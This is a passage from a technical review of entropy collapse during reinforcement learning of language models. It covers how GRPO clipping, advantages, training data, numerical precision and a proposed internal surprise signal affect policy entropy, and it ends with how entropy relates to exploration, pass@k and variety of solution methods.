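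The curve also describes progress within a single run, so it can't be used to rank training methods. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* compared six methods on two Qwen2.5 models and found no stable relationship between entropy and accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero in the first quarter of training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.0% on a set of math problems, about the same as GRPO's 71.8%.

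### Clipping

GRPO usually makes several updates on each batch of rollouts, and clipping limits how far they can go. For each token, the training program computes the ratio r of its current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. The token's contribution to the objective is

min[ r A, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) A ]

The clip function replaces r with the nearest limit if r falls outside the range. With both ε values at the usual 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. If a token has a positive advantage, its contribution stops growing once r exceeds 1.2, so the token no longer affects the update. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once r drops below 0.8.

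Park and colleagues call these two limits clip-high and clip-low. They proved that under certain conditions clip-high lowers entropy and clip-low raises it, compared with the same update without clipping. The main condition is that one token has most of the probability, which is common in language models. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, the share of positions where the top token had a probability of at least 0.9 rose from 78% at the start to 92% after 360 steps.

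The condition matters because a small change in the top token's probability is a large relative change for the other tokens. If the top token goes from 0.95 to 0.97, the others share 0.03 instead of 0.05, so their probabilities fall by 40%, well past the lower limit. If it drops to 0.93, the others gain 40% and pass the upper limit. In both cases, the top token's probability changes by only about 2% and stays within the limits.

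Clipping therefore mostly affects unlikely tokens. Clip-high lowers entropy by blocking further rewards for them, and clip-low raises it by blocking further penalties. Park and colleagues found that clipping had no such bias in a model with random weights, whose predictions are nearly uniform, and that entropy stayed roughly constant.

Jin and colleagues' results with Qwen2.5-Math-7B fit this account. Its entropy before training was 0.37 nats, and they varied one setting at a time:

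| Setting | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2, four updates per batch | 0.018 |
| ε_high raised to 0.28 (looser clip-high) | 0.539 |
| ε_low raised to 0.28 (looser clip-low) | 0.016 |
| ε_low reduced to 0.12 (tighter clip-low) | 0.047 |
| No clipping | 0.067 |
| Both limits at 0.2, one update per batch | 0.118 |

Entropy also fell a long way without clipping, so clipping is not the only cause of the decline. The last row also shows this. With a single update per batch, the current probabilities are still the ones the model sampled from, so r is 1 and neither limit applies.

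### Random rewards

Random rewards make it possible to study clipping separately from learning. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) derives the entropy change from updating on one sampled token a:

ΔH ≈ −η A [u(a) − average u], where u(v) = p(v) [ln p(v) + H]

With an advantage of 1, the change in the three-token example is −0.14η if the model samples A, +0.33η for B and +0.32η for C. The model samples A much more often, and the average comes to

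0.7 × (−0.14η) + 0.2 × 0.33η + 0.1 × 0.32η = 0

If advantages are independent of which token the model sampled, the expected change in entropy is zero to a first approximation. Any consistent trend must come from something else, such as clipping.

Park and colleagues gave models random rewards with both clipping limits at 0.2. Entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, so clip-high evidently had a larger effect than clip-low. Tightening clip-high lowered entropy further, and tightening clip-low raised it. Falling entropy is therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything about the task.

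Real rewards also lower entropy. With clip-high off and clip-low on, entropy rose under random rewards but fell under real ones, although the two experiments used Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Park and colleagues attribute the fall to training suppressing incorrect lines of reasoning.

The proofs use simplified updates, but developers usually train with AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts each weight's step according to its past gradients. To check whether this matters, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B for one AdamW update with real rewards, then made four copies of the model and optimizer state. They gave each copy a second update with clip-low, clip-high, both or neither, and measured entropy on the same text. Clip-low raised entropy by about 0.0005 to 0.0006 nats, and clip-high lowered it by about 0.0015. These directions match the theory, but the test covers only one update, so it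 doesn't show how the effects build up over a full run.

### Training data and numerical precision

A narrow set of problems also makes collapse worse. Jin and colleagues trained models on subsets drawn from a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and smaller subsets led to lower entropy. At all but one size, a subset of similar problems led to lower entropy than a random subset, likely because training on similar problems keeps rewarding the same few solutions. A model trained on 616 problems performed about as well as one trained on the full set, so the loss of entropy did not necessarily reduce accuracy.

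Numerical precision may also contribute. Many developers train in BF16, a 16-bit number format that stores logits between 16 and 32 only to the nearest 0.125. Often one program generates the rollouts and another computes the updates, and rounding differences can lead them to assign different probabilities to the same token. Training then updates a slightly different distribution from the one that generated the rollouts.

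In the three-token example, suppose the program that generates rollouts samples A, B and C with probabilities of 0.72, 0.19 and 0.09, while the training program still calculates 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The average entropy change would be about −0.01η instead of zero if every sampled token had an advantage of 1, and about +0.01η if every advantage were −1. Rounding could therefore raise or lower entropy, depending on the advantages.

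In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) mention work on numerical consistency among several attempts to stabilize training. They note that reducing mismatches between the two programs helps in some settings but doesn't reliably prevent training from failing. This evidence concerns instability in general, and none of the experiments above measured how much rounding contributes to entropy collapse.

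### Correct or incorrect answers?

Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. When they left out all tokens with negative advantages, entropy ended at 0.015 nats, slightly below the 0.018 of standard GRPO. When they left out all tokens with positive advantages instead, it ended at 0.88, more than twice its level before training. Leaving out a small random selection of tokens with positive advantages also slowed the collapse.

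They explain that a model mostly samples likely tokens, so positive advantages mostly strengthen tokens that are already likely. That can't be the whole explanation, because the three-token calculation shows that rewarding every sample equally has no effect on entropy on average, at first order. The rare samples of B and C each raise entropy by more than a sample of A lowers it. Either positive advantages go disproportionately to likely tokens, or they lower entropy through effects the formula leaves out.

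The first possibility has some support, since Jin and colleagues found that the model gave correct answers higher probabilities than incorrect ones even before training. The rise in entropy when training uses only negative advantages is harder to explain. If unlikely tokens are more common in incorrect answers, penalising those answers should lower entropy. Clip-low may explain part of the rise because it blocks some of those penalties.

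Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange*, reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that early entropy reduction comes mainly from incorrect answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tracked entropy separately in correct and incorrect answers. Incorrect answers had higher entropy, and their entropy fell faster early in training, when accuracy was rising quickly. Entropy fell fastest for tokens that appeared only in incorrect answers. Many of the tokens with the largest declines, such as "ornament" and "flirt", had nothing to do with mathematics. Over the same period, the model produced fewer answers with garbled text, mixed languages or a wrongly formatted result.

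Jin and colleagues changed which tokens the model learned from, which gives evidence about what causes entropy to fall, whereas Deng and colleagues only observed where it fell. Rewarding correct answers could also lower entropy in incorrect ones, because the same weights produce both. For example, if a model learns from correct answers to stay in one language, its choice of language will be less uncertain in all its answers, including incorrect ones.

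Changes in the answers could also explain part of Deng and colleagues' result. As garbled answers become rare, the remaining incorrect ones are easier to predict. Average entropy in incorrect answers would then fall even if the model's predictions on any given text stayed the same.

The training settings differed as well:

| | Jin and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
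| Upper clipping limit in the main run | 1.2 | 1.28 |
| Updates per batch | Up to 4 | 16 |
| Evidence | Trained on one sign of advantage at a time | Tracked entropy in correct and incorrect answers |

A looser upper limit lets training reward unlikely tokens for longer, which raises entropy. Positive advantages may therefore have lowered entropy less in Deng and colleagues' run than in Jin and colleagues' standard run.

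*Not All Entropy Is Equal* supports part of Deng and colleagues' account. It found that incorrect answers had higher entropy than correct answers to the same questions in all 12 comparisons, though two of the differences could be due to chance. It also found that a few tokens account for most of the positive covariance, the part that lowers entropy, in incorrect answers. For GRPO with the 7-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of tokens accounted for 92% of the positive covariance in incorrect answers and 10% in correct ones. These are shares within each group, so they do not show which group lowers entropy more overall.

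### How well does covariance predict entropy?

Researchers have tested the covariance account in several ways, with very different results. Cui and colleagues treated each whole answer as a single action and compared the covariance with the change in entropy at each step. According to the abstract, the two match exactly, but the paper shows only that their curves have similar shapes. Jin and colleagues found that the covariance of log probability and advantage was only weakly correlated with changes in entropy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports that covariance predicted the direction of entropy's change in 42 of 44 cases.

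| Study | Stand-in for the change in logits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Advantages of whole answers | Curves of similar shape |
| Jin and colleagues | Advantages | Weak correlation |
| *Not All Entropy Is Equal* | None, as it measured the logits directly | Right direction in 42 of 44 cases, R² of 0.94 |
| YSS and colleagues | Advantages of sampled tokens | Correlations of 0.52 to 0.94 with entropy before training failed |

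Most of the disagreement disappears once we separate the account's two claims, first that changes in logits determine the change in entropy, and second that advantages determine the changes in logits. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* tested only the first. It compared successive checkpoints from 11 training runs and calculated the covariance from the measured change in every token's logit. The predicted changes in entropy were almost exactly the right size on average, with a median error of 13%.

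The old probabilities and the logit changes together determine the new entropy exactly, so that result mainly shows that the changes between checkpoints were small enough for a first-order approximation. It doesn't show why the logits changed. The runs also used only one random seed and LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

Jin and colleagues used advantages instead, so their test depends on the second step too. They suspect the test failed because the theory assumes plain gradient descent. Under AdamW, a logit's change depends on past gradients as well as current advantages. Park and colleagues' test with copied models suggests that AdamW doesn't reverse the effects of clipping, but it could still make the size of each change hard to predict.

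The way researchers estimate covariance may also be a problem. Cui and colleagues' formula for individual tokens multiplies two differences, a token's log probability minus the batch average and its advantage minus the batch average. The theory instead compares a token with the alternatives in its own context. Suppose a context has three possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the average surprise in the batch is 0.3 nats. The first token's surprise is 0.69 nats, which is above the batch average, so the batch formula predicts that rewarding it will raise entropy. But the entropy in its own context is 1.03 nats, which is higher than the token's surprise, so rewarding it lowers entropy.

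Such errors matter because contributions in opposite directions nearly cancel. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues' measure averaged 0.003 over all tokens. The top half of tokens averaged 0.152, so the bottom half must have averaged about −0.146, and a modest error in either half could reverse the predicted direction. The top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65 and account for roughly a third of the overall average.

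### When entropy rises

Entropy can also rise during reinforcement learning. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), which studies the training of agents, proves that entropy rises when the covariance is negative, the reverse of the usual result. YSS and colleagues studied runs of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B in which rewards suddenly dropped and entropy rose sharply at about the same time. They deliberately chose settings under which training failed.

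Researchers estimated the entropy change from each sampled token using its advantage and the model's output probabilities, then added up the estimates over training. The running total broadly followed measured entropy until training failed. Such correlations can be misleading, because any two quantities that rise over the same period will be correlated.

Their intervention provides better evidence. When they ignored tokens whose updates should raise entropy by more than a set amount, training remained stable in all four combinations of model and dataset. When they also ignored tokens whose updates should lower entropy considerably, entropy rose and training failed earlier than it did without any filter. For Gemma3-4B on one set of mathematics problems, it failed after about 250 steps instead of 500. Learning from fewer tokens therefore can't by itself explain the improvement. The estimate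 apparently gets the direction of many updates right, even though it leaves out the interactions between contexts.

In another experiment, YSS and colleagues trained SmolLM-3B only on tokens that were relatively likely in their context. Entropy rose and training failed, whereas training only on relatively unlikely tokens was stable. Rewarding likely tokens lowers entropy and penalizing them raises it, so the penalties must have had the larger effect in this run. This fits Jin and colleagues' finding that negative advantages can raise entropy, and it shows that the balance between the four cases can differ between training runs.

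Park and colleagues' method of copying a model partway through training could help settle both disputes. Researchers could start two copies from the same checkpoint, apply only the updates with positive advantages to one and only those with negative advantages to the other, and run the experiment with both AdamW and plain gradient descent. Measuring entropy on the same set of correct and incorrect answers would show which updates lower it, on which answers, and how much the optimizer matters.

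## Whether the surprise signal contributes to collapse during training

Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that an internal surprise signal could also contribute to entropy collapse, although the covariance account doesn't involve one. Post-training makes a model more confident when it writes as the assistant, so more of the tokens in its answers are unsurprising. If unsurprising tokens lower the entropy of the next prediction, the answer becomes even more predictable, which lowers surprise further.

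They offer this cascade as one possible reason why SFT and DPO are enough to make a model least uncertain on its own text. It would operate while the model reads, with fixed weights. To explain entropy collapse during reinforcement learning, the hypothesis also needs training to turn this temporary effect into a lasting one, a step they do not spell out. The full argument then has five steps:

| Step | Support |
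|---|---|
| Post-training makes the model more confident on assistant text | Strong |
| The model's own tokens then surprise it less | Follows from the definitions when sampling at temperature 1 |
| Low surprise lowers the entropy of the next prediction | Some causal evidence, from one model family |
| The reduction builds up along the answer | Conflicting |
| Training on such answers makes the reduction lasting | Conjecture |

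### More confidence and less surprise

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the effective number of options per token in base and post-trained models, mostly from the Llama family. Post-trained models typically had between a half and a fifth as many options as their base versions. At the start of an answer, post-training could reduce the number from 12 to 1.2, an entropy drop from 2.48 to 0.18 nats.

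Much of the collapse happens before any reinforcement learning. In one series of checkpoints, SFT cut the number of options in story writing from 4.05 to 2.35, and further training with either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning method, lowered it only to 2.17. Whether SFT or DPO has the larger effect varies between models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, SFT caused a 42% reduction and DPO a 21% reduction, while in the 13-billion-parameter model the reductions were 15% for SFT and 26% for DPO.

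When the model samples at a temperature of 1, average surprise equals average entropy, so surprise falls as entropy falls. Average excess surprise stays at zero, so the feedback hypothesis can hold only if the network responds to surprise itself. Neither the steering experiment nor the substitution test establishes that it does.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues also shows that a token's content can matter more than how surprising it is. The base version of Llama-3-70B wrote answers, but whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a word instead. Most of these insertions came early in the answer, and the base model's entropy then dropped quickly. The inserted words must have been fairly surprising to the base model, since it gave no token a high probability at those points. They probably lowered entropy by settling what kind of answer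 would follow, as an opening like "Sure" does.

In the other experiment, a model planning a task received a message from its environment. A warehouse robot, for example, might learn that a cart was blocking its corridor. Entropy was generally higher after setbacks like this than after messages reporting normal progress. This is consistent with a surprise signal, but a setback also leaves more to decide, so a model that predicted well would become less certain even without such a signal.

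### What the fitted equation predicts

In the equation fitted to the substitution test, the sensitivity a drops out on average when a model samples its own tokens at a temperature of 1, which leaves an average proportional change of β per token. Entropy doesn't drift if β is zero, as on web text, and falls if β is negative, as in the chat condition. If β stayed the same at every token, entropy after n tokens would be about

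H(n) ≈ (1 + β)ⁿ × H(0)

If β were −0.1, for example, about 35% of the original entropy (0.9¹⁰) would remain after ten tokens, and 0.5% after 50.

This apparent cascade provides little support for feedback through surprise, because the average decline would be the same if a were zero. In the equation, a contributes to the decline only if the sampled tokens are less surprising than expected, for example because the program samples at a lower temperature.

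The calculation also can't describe a whole answer, because the β fitted in chat applies only to the first token of a reply. Entropy may be unusually high there and then settle at a lower level. Suppose it starts at 1 nat and each token closes one eighth of the gap between the current entropy and 0.2 nats. The first token lowers entropy by 10%, just as a constant β of −0.1 would, but the two rules soon diverge:

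| Tokens written | Entropy with β fixed at −0.1 (nats) | Entropy settling towards 0.2 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.20 |

Measurements at the first token cannot distinguish between them, but real answers look more like the last column. Under a constant β of −0.1, a 1,000-token answer that began at 1 nat of entropy would average 0.01 nats. But Yang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which writes long chains of reasoning, averaged about 0.21 nats, or 1.23 effective options per token, even at a temperature of 0.6.

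Proportional changes also don't compound the way the formula assumes, so their average can be far from zero without any lasting rise or fall in entropy. For example, if entropy alternates between 1 nat at the start of each word and 0.1 nats in the middle, the changes alternate between −90% and +900%. They average +405%, even though entropy has no overall trend across the text.

### Does entropy fall along real answers?

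Direct measurements disagree on how entropy changes as a model generates text. Cao and colleagues had base models from four families continue encyclopedia articles, stories and computer programs at a temperature of 1, with 5,000 examples per setting and up to 1,024 tokens per sample. Entropy rose as the models generated text, while their average surprise on the human-written originals stayed level or fell slightly. Entropy stayed roughly flat in Asvin G. and Lindsey's smaller experiment, which used 20 continuations by base Llama. Yang and colleagues found that entropy usually fell in both base and post-trained models.

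The sampling method could explain much of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. In the earlier three-token example, this rules out C. The average surprise, measured against the original probabilities, drops from 0.80 to 0.64 nats, so excess surprise averages about −0.17. If low excess surprise lowers entropy, we would expect entropy to decline gradually even with β at zero. Rollouts sampled from the full distribution, as in Park and colleagues' training runs, don't have this bias.

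The studies also used different starting points. Cao and colleagues gave each model the first 128 tokens of the text it had to continue, while Yang and colleagues mostly measured answers from the first token, when a model still has to choose a format and an approach.

The rise in entropy in Cao and colleagues' experiment also shows how a linear fit can mislead. They suggest that a model occasionally generates a rare token it has learned little about, which disrupts the text that follows. If a few very surprising tokens raise entropy more than a linear fit predicts, they can outweigh the many unsurprising ones, and entropy would rise even though excess surprise averages zero.

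Yang and colleagues came closer to testing the feedback directly. They replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a generated text with random tokens and let the model continue. Entropy jumped, then generally fell again as the model added its own text. Post-trained models returned to low entropy faster than base models.

A model's own text lowers its entropy compared with random tokens. But random tokens are meaningless and ungrammatical, and the model may recover from them only because it has coherent text to continue again. Yang and colleagues do not claim to know the mechanism. Base models also recovered, so the effect doesn't require post-training, though post-training seems to strengthen it.

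### From one answer to the next

A drop in entropy during one answer does not by itself carry over to the next prompt. It lasts only if low entropy in one rollout changes the weights in a way that lowers entropy in later rollouts. A more confident model samples likely tokens more often, but that alone has no first-order effect on entropy on average, so the rewards, the clipping rule or some other part of training must cause the decrease.

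There is some evidence that low entropy leads to further losses. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compares GRPO runs that started from models with different amounts of SFT:

| Passes through the SFT data | Entropy at step 10 (nats) | Entropy at step 400 (nats) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.078 | 0.049 | 37% |
| 5.8 | 0.018 | 0.004 | 78% |

The model that started with less entropy lost a larger share of it, as expected if the process is self-reinforcing. However, it lost only about half as many nats (0.014 against 0.029). More SFT also changes many things besides entropy.

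The paper itself describes a feedback loop that doesn't involve surprise. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the average variance of the scores in a group of g answers is

p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

If correct answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, the expected variance of the scores across eight answers is 0.22 when the model succeeds half the time and 0.04 when it succeeds 95% of the time. As the answers become more alike, the model has less to learn from. According to the paper, leftover momentum in the optimizer and weight decay, which gradually shrinks the weights, then continue to degrade the model's abilities.

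*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) describes another way that training a model on its own answers can make it lastingly more confident. The final hidden states of unrelated texts often point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. Rewarding a token in one context therefore also raises that token's logit in many others. Because the model usually samples tokens that already have high probability, these updates tend to make those tokens even more likely.

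This part of the update reverses when the reward is negative. GRPO's advantages average to zero within a group, so Tomihari's argument alone does not establish the net direction. But it does show how confidence could spread between contexts without any internal measure of surprise.

Tomihari also trained Pythia-2.8B with GRPO and found that the entropy of the first token of each answer fell steadily over training. The model predicts that token before it has generated any of the answer, so unsurprising answer tokens can't have lowered its entropy. Surprise could still contribute to the decline in entropy at later tokens, but something else must account for the decline at the first token.

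### Collapse without a surprise signal

An even simpler system poses a more serious problem for the hypothesis. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) trained a tabular policy, a list of logits with one for each of 20 possible outputs. Three outputs were correct, and the policy chose one output per attempt. It had no hidden states and no earlier tokens, so it could not have a signal of surprise at earlier tokens. GRPO still concentrated the policy's probability on one of the correct outputs.

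The reason is that GRPO gives all correct outputs the same advantage, A, but the policy samples the likelier ones more often, so their logits receive larger total updates. For two correct outputs with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected change in the gap between their logits is

Δ(z₁ − z₂) ≈ η A K (p₁ − p₂)

Here η is the step size and K is the number of samples. The gap grows in proportion to 0.2 when the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, and in proportion to 0.5 once they reach 0.6 and 0.1. Eventually the less likely output rarely appears. At a probability of 1%, it appears in only about 8% of groups of eight samples, and training can't reward an output that the policy never samples.

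Lochab and colleagues did five training runs from each of three starting points. When one of the three correct outputs started out more likely than the others, it came to dominate in every run. The final entropy among correct outputs was 16% of its maximum after a strongly uneven start and 32% after a mildly uneven one. When all three outputs started out equally likely, one still came to dominate in every run, but which one varied by chance. The first output dominated in three runs and each of the others in one.

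Collapse therefore doesn't require an internal surprise signal. The experiment doesn't show how much this mechanism contributes in a language model, where millions of contexts share the same weights and policy entropy is averaged over tokens instead of whole solutions. A language model could collapse for the same reason as the tabular policy, but faster because of its surprise signal.

How much faster would depend on what the signal responds to. Suppose that entropy on the model's own text settles at

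H = b + gS

where b is the entropy that the context would produce without the signal and g is the signal's strength. On the model's own text the average surprise S equals H, so

H = b/(1 − g)

If training lowers b by 0.10 nats, entropy falls by 0.11 nats when g is 0.1 and by 0.20 nats when g is 0.5. As long as g is below 1, each round of feedback lowers entropy by less than the last and the decline levels off, so feedback need not drive entropy to zero. If the network responds only to excess surprise, the added term averages zero, so there is no amplification.

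A signal of this kind would also amplify increases in entropy. In the unstable runs that YSS and colleagues studied, entropy rose as rewards collapsed, and greater surprise could have pushed it up further. Whether entropy rose or fell would still depend on training. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* reports that some policy gradient algorithms naturally preserve entropy while others quickly lose it, which would be hard to explain if feedback within the model were enough to cause collapse.

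The signal might also affect where entropy falls. Feedback from one token to the next within an answer should make entropy fall more in later tokens than in the first, and more on the model's own text than on text to which it assigns low probability. Developers who track only average policy entropy would miss both patterns.

### Tests

No one appears to have published a test of the feedback hypothesis during reinforcement learning. A fairly cheap one would need only two checkpoints, from before and after training, and answers written by each. Each checkpoint would process both sets of answers. With made-up numbers, the average entropies might be:

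| | Answers from before training | Answers from after training |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Model after training | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Policy entropy has fallen by 0.35 nats, from 0.40 to 0.05. The new weights lower it by 0.15 on the old answers, and the new answers lower it by 0.10 in the old model. The remaining 0.10 appears only when the new model reads its own answers. Feedback through the text would contribute to these last two amounts, so if both were close to zero, feedback could explain little of the fall. A large value for either would only suggest feedback, because the new answers might simply be easier to predict.

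The checkpoints need to be compared on the same text. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* points out that each checkpoint writes different answers, so ordinary training curves mix changes in the model with changes in the text. The paper also separates uncertainty about connecting words and formatting from uncertainty about content. For example, a model might become certain that it will write "therefore" but remain unsure which number comes next. The same method could show which kind of uncertainty the feedback affects.

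Researchers could also repeat the substitution test at many points during training and track a and β. They would need to use the same contexts each time, measure in the middle of answers as well as at the start, and weight tokens by their probability. Including contexts with different entropies would let them estimate the effects of surprise and prior entropy separately. If surprise helps cause collapse, runs in which the model responds more strongly to it should lose entropy faster, other things being equal. If a and β change only after entropy has fallen, the changes are more likely to be consequences of the collapse than causes.

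The most direct test would remove the surprise signal during training. Researchers would train several copies of one checkpoint on the same prompts. In one copy, they would hold the hidden states' component along the surprise directions at its average value, both while the model generates rollouts and while it trains on them. In the control copies, they would do the same to randomly chosen directions with similar natural variation. If entropy fell by 0.3 nats in the controls and by 0.2 without the surprise signal, the signal would account for about a third of the decline.

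Blocking the surprise signal may change entropy immediately, so researchers should measure later changes from each copy's new level. Blocking may also make the model less accurate, which would change the rewards and therefore the updates. Researchers would have to find the surprise directions separately for the model's own text, because they may differ there. They would also have to repeat the search during training, because the network could learn to represent surprise in another way.

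A simpler version would intervene only after training. Researchers would take a model whose entropy had collapsed and reset its surprise signal to the level typical before training. If entropy recovered substantially, the signal would be helping to keep it low. If entropy barely changed, the collapse would no longer depend on the signal, although the signal could still have sped it up earlier in training.

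## Exploration and the training methods that protect it

Developers worry about entropy collapse mainly because it limits exploration. In RLVR, exploration means sampling different answers to a problem. Training can only reinforce answers that the model generates, so a model that keeps giving the same answers is unlikely to find a better one.

### Groups with nothing to compare

When all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero, so GRPO has no gradient to learn from. Identical answers always have this result, and varied ones can too, for example if all eight are wrong in different ways. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that g independent answers all get the same score is

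pᵍ + (1 − p)ᵍ

With eight answers, this is 0.8% when p is 0.5, 43% when it is 0.1 or 0.9, and 85% when it is 0.02.

Researchers often measure what a model can reach through exploration with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a rigid model always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the rest, while a varied model solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten attempts per problem, the rigid model still solves 50% and the varied one 99.9%. GRPO can learn only from the varied model, because it compares rewards among answers to the same problem, and the rigid model's answers to any one problem all earn the same reward.

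*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, a workshop paper at the ICML 2026 conference, tested whether entropy before reinforcement learning predicts pass@10 later. Its experiments gave Qwen2.5-Coder-3B different amounts of SFT on the same programming data and then ran GRPO from each checkpoint. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Passes through the SFT data | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | pass@1 before GRPO | Best pass@10 during GRPO | pass@10 after GRPO, larger evaluation |
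|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

Across the 15 runs, the best pass@10 was positively correlated with entropy before GRPO (rank correlation 0.69) and negatively correlated with pass@1 before GRPO (−0.75). Developers who started from the checkpoint with the highest pass@1, as is common, would have picked the worst one. The differences were much smaller in the larger evaluation, which used 128 samples per problem instead of 20, and all five models in that evaluation had a lower pass@10 after GRPO than before.

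The paper attributes the poor results to groups whose answers all receive the same score, which give the model no training signal. In one run from the most heavily fine-tuned checkpoint, pass@1 had dropped to 2% by step 200, so at least 85% of groups would have had identical scores. (The true share is higher if some problems are harder than others.) Larger groups help only a little. More than half of all groups carry no signal when p, the chance of a correct answer, is below 8.3% with eight answers per group, or below 4.2% with sixteen. The missing signal explains why the model stopped learning, but not why pass@1 fell so far, since making answers more alike does not make them wrong.

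Entropy was a poor predictor of GRPO results in the other model tested, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. All four checkpoints improved slightly under GRPO, and the one with the highest initial entropy finished with the lowest pass@10. These checkpoints solved 35% to 41% of problems on the first attempt, so few groups of sampled answers would have lacked a training signal. The study also measured entropy only at the first token of each answer, and this value can differ greatly from policy entropy.

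Raising entropy indiscriminately did not help. Label smoothing trains a model to give a little probability to every token in its vocabulary. In a single run on the most heavily fine-tuned checkpoint, it raised pass@1 before GRPO to 60%, but the best pass@10 during GRPO was only 21.4%, the lowest in the study. The paper attributes this to label smoothing adding probability to tokens whether or not they could lead to a correct solution.

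### Different words or different solutions

Suppose a model has to prove that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050. It always pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, and its proof is 200 tokens long. At 20 points it picks "so", "thus", "hence" or "therefore" with equal probability, and every other token has probability 1. Each of the 20 choices has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, so the average over the proof is 0.14 nats per token.

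A different model's first token selects either pairing the numbers or proof by induction, with equal probability. Every later token is deterministic. The model's entropy averages ln 2 / 200, or 0.003 nats per token. This is one-fortieth of the other model's entropy, even though this model uses two methods and the other uses only one.

The entropy of a whole answer divides exactly into these two kinds of variety:

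H(answer) = H(method) + average H(wording, given the method)

The model with many synonyms has 0 nats in the first term, which measures variety in methods, and 27.7 in the second, which measures variety in wording. The model with two methods has 0.69 and 0. Policy entropy combines both terms, and wording can easily make up most of the total because an answer contains many more choices of words than of methods.

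*Not All Entropy Is Equal* first separates answers by whether they earned a reward:

H(answer) = H(correct or not) + p × H(correct answers) + (1 − p) × H(incorrect answers)

Here p is the chance of a correct answer. A loss of entropy among correct answers may mean only that the model uses fewer wordings. The paper calls the loss solution-mode collapse if the model loses distinct, valid methods.

It measures this variety with the effective number of methods, which is e raised to the entropy of the choice of method. For example, if a model's valid solutions use three methods with frequencies of 50%, 30% and 20%, the effective number is 2.8. If training shifts the frequencies to 90%, 5% and 5%, the effective number drops to 1.5, so the model has retained 53% of its variety. The model can still use all three methods, but a group of eight answers may now contain only one.

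The paper compared several training methods on Qwen2.5-7B. DAPO is a version of GRPO with a looser upper clipping limit, EP-GRPO adjusts advantages according to entropy, and KL-Cov, described below, restrains certain tokens. Greedy accuracy is the share of problems the model solves with greedy decoding.

| Training | Greedy accuracy on MATH500 | pass@64 on MATH500 | Variety of methods retained |
|---|---|---|---|
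| None | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| KL-Cov | 68.6% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 77.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

Training about doubled greedy accuracy, but no method raised pass@64 above its original level. The models became much more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally. GTPO, which had driven entropy almost to zero with little effect on greedy accuracy, lost the most variety and had the lowest pass@64. The five trained models rank in the same order by variety and by pass@64. This is only suggestive because each was run once, and the correlation was somewhat weaker in the 3-billion-parameter model (0.81).

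### Reasoning that no longer fits the problem

Entropy can also stay high while a model's reasoning becomes generic. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained models as multi-turn agents on tasks such as box-pushing puzzles, mathematics and web shopping. Without countermeasures, the reasoning still varied between attempts at the same problem but became increasingly similar across different problems. They call this template collapse.

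If X is the prompt and Z is the reasoning, the overall variety of reasoning is

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

The last term measures how varied the reasoning is for a given prompt, and ordinary entropy measurements approximate it. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning reveals about the prompt that produced it. In template collapse, the mutual information falls while the last term stays high.

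To estimate mutual information, the researchers collected reasoning from a batch of prompts and had the model calculate the probability of each piece of reasoning given each prompt in the batch. Reasoning that is specific to its own prompt should usually be most probable given that prompt. With 64 prompts, completely generic reasoning would match its own prompt only 1.6% of the time. During training, the match rate declined before task performance did. Across runs with different settings, the best measure of mutual information had a correlation of 0.39 with success, while measures of entropy had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14.

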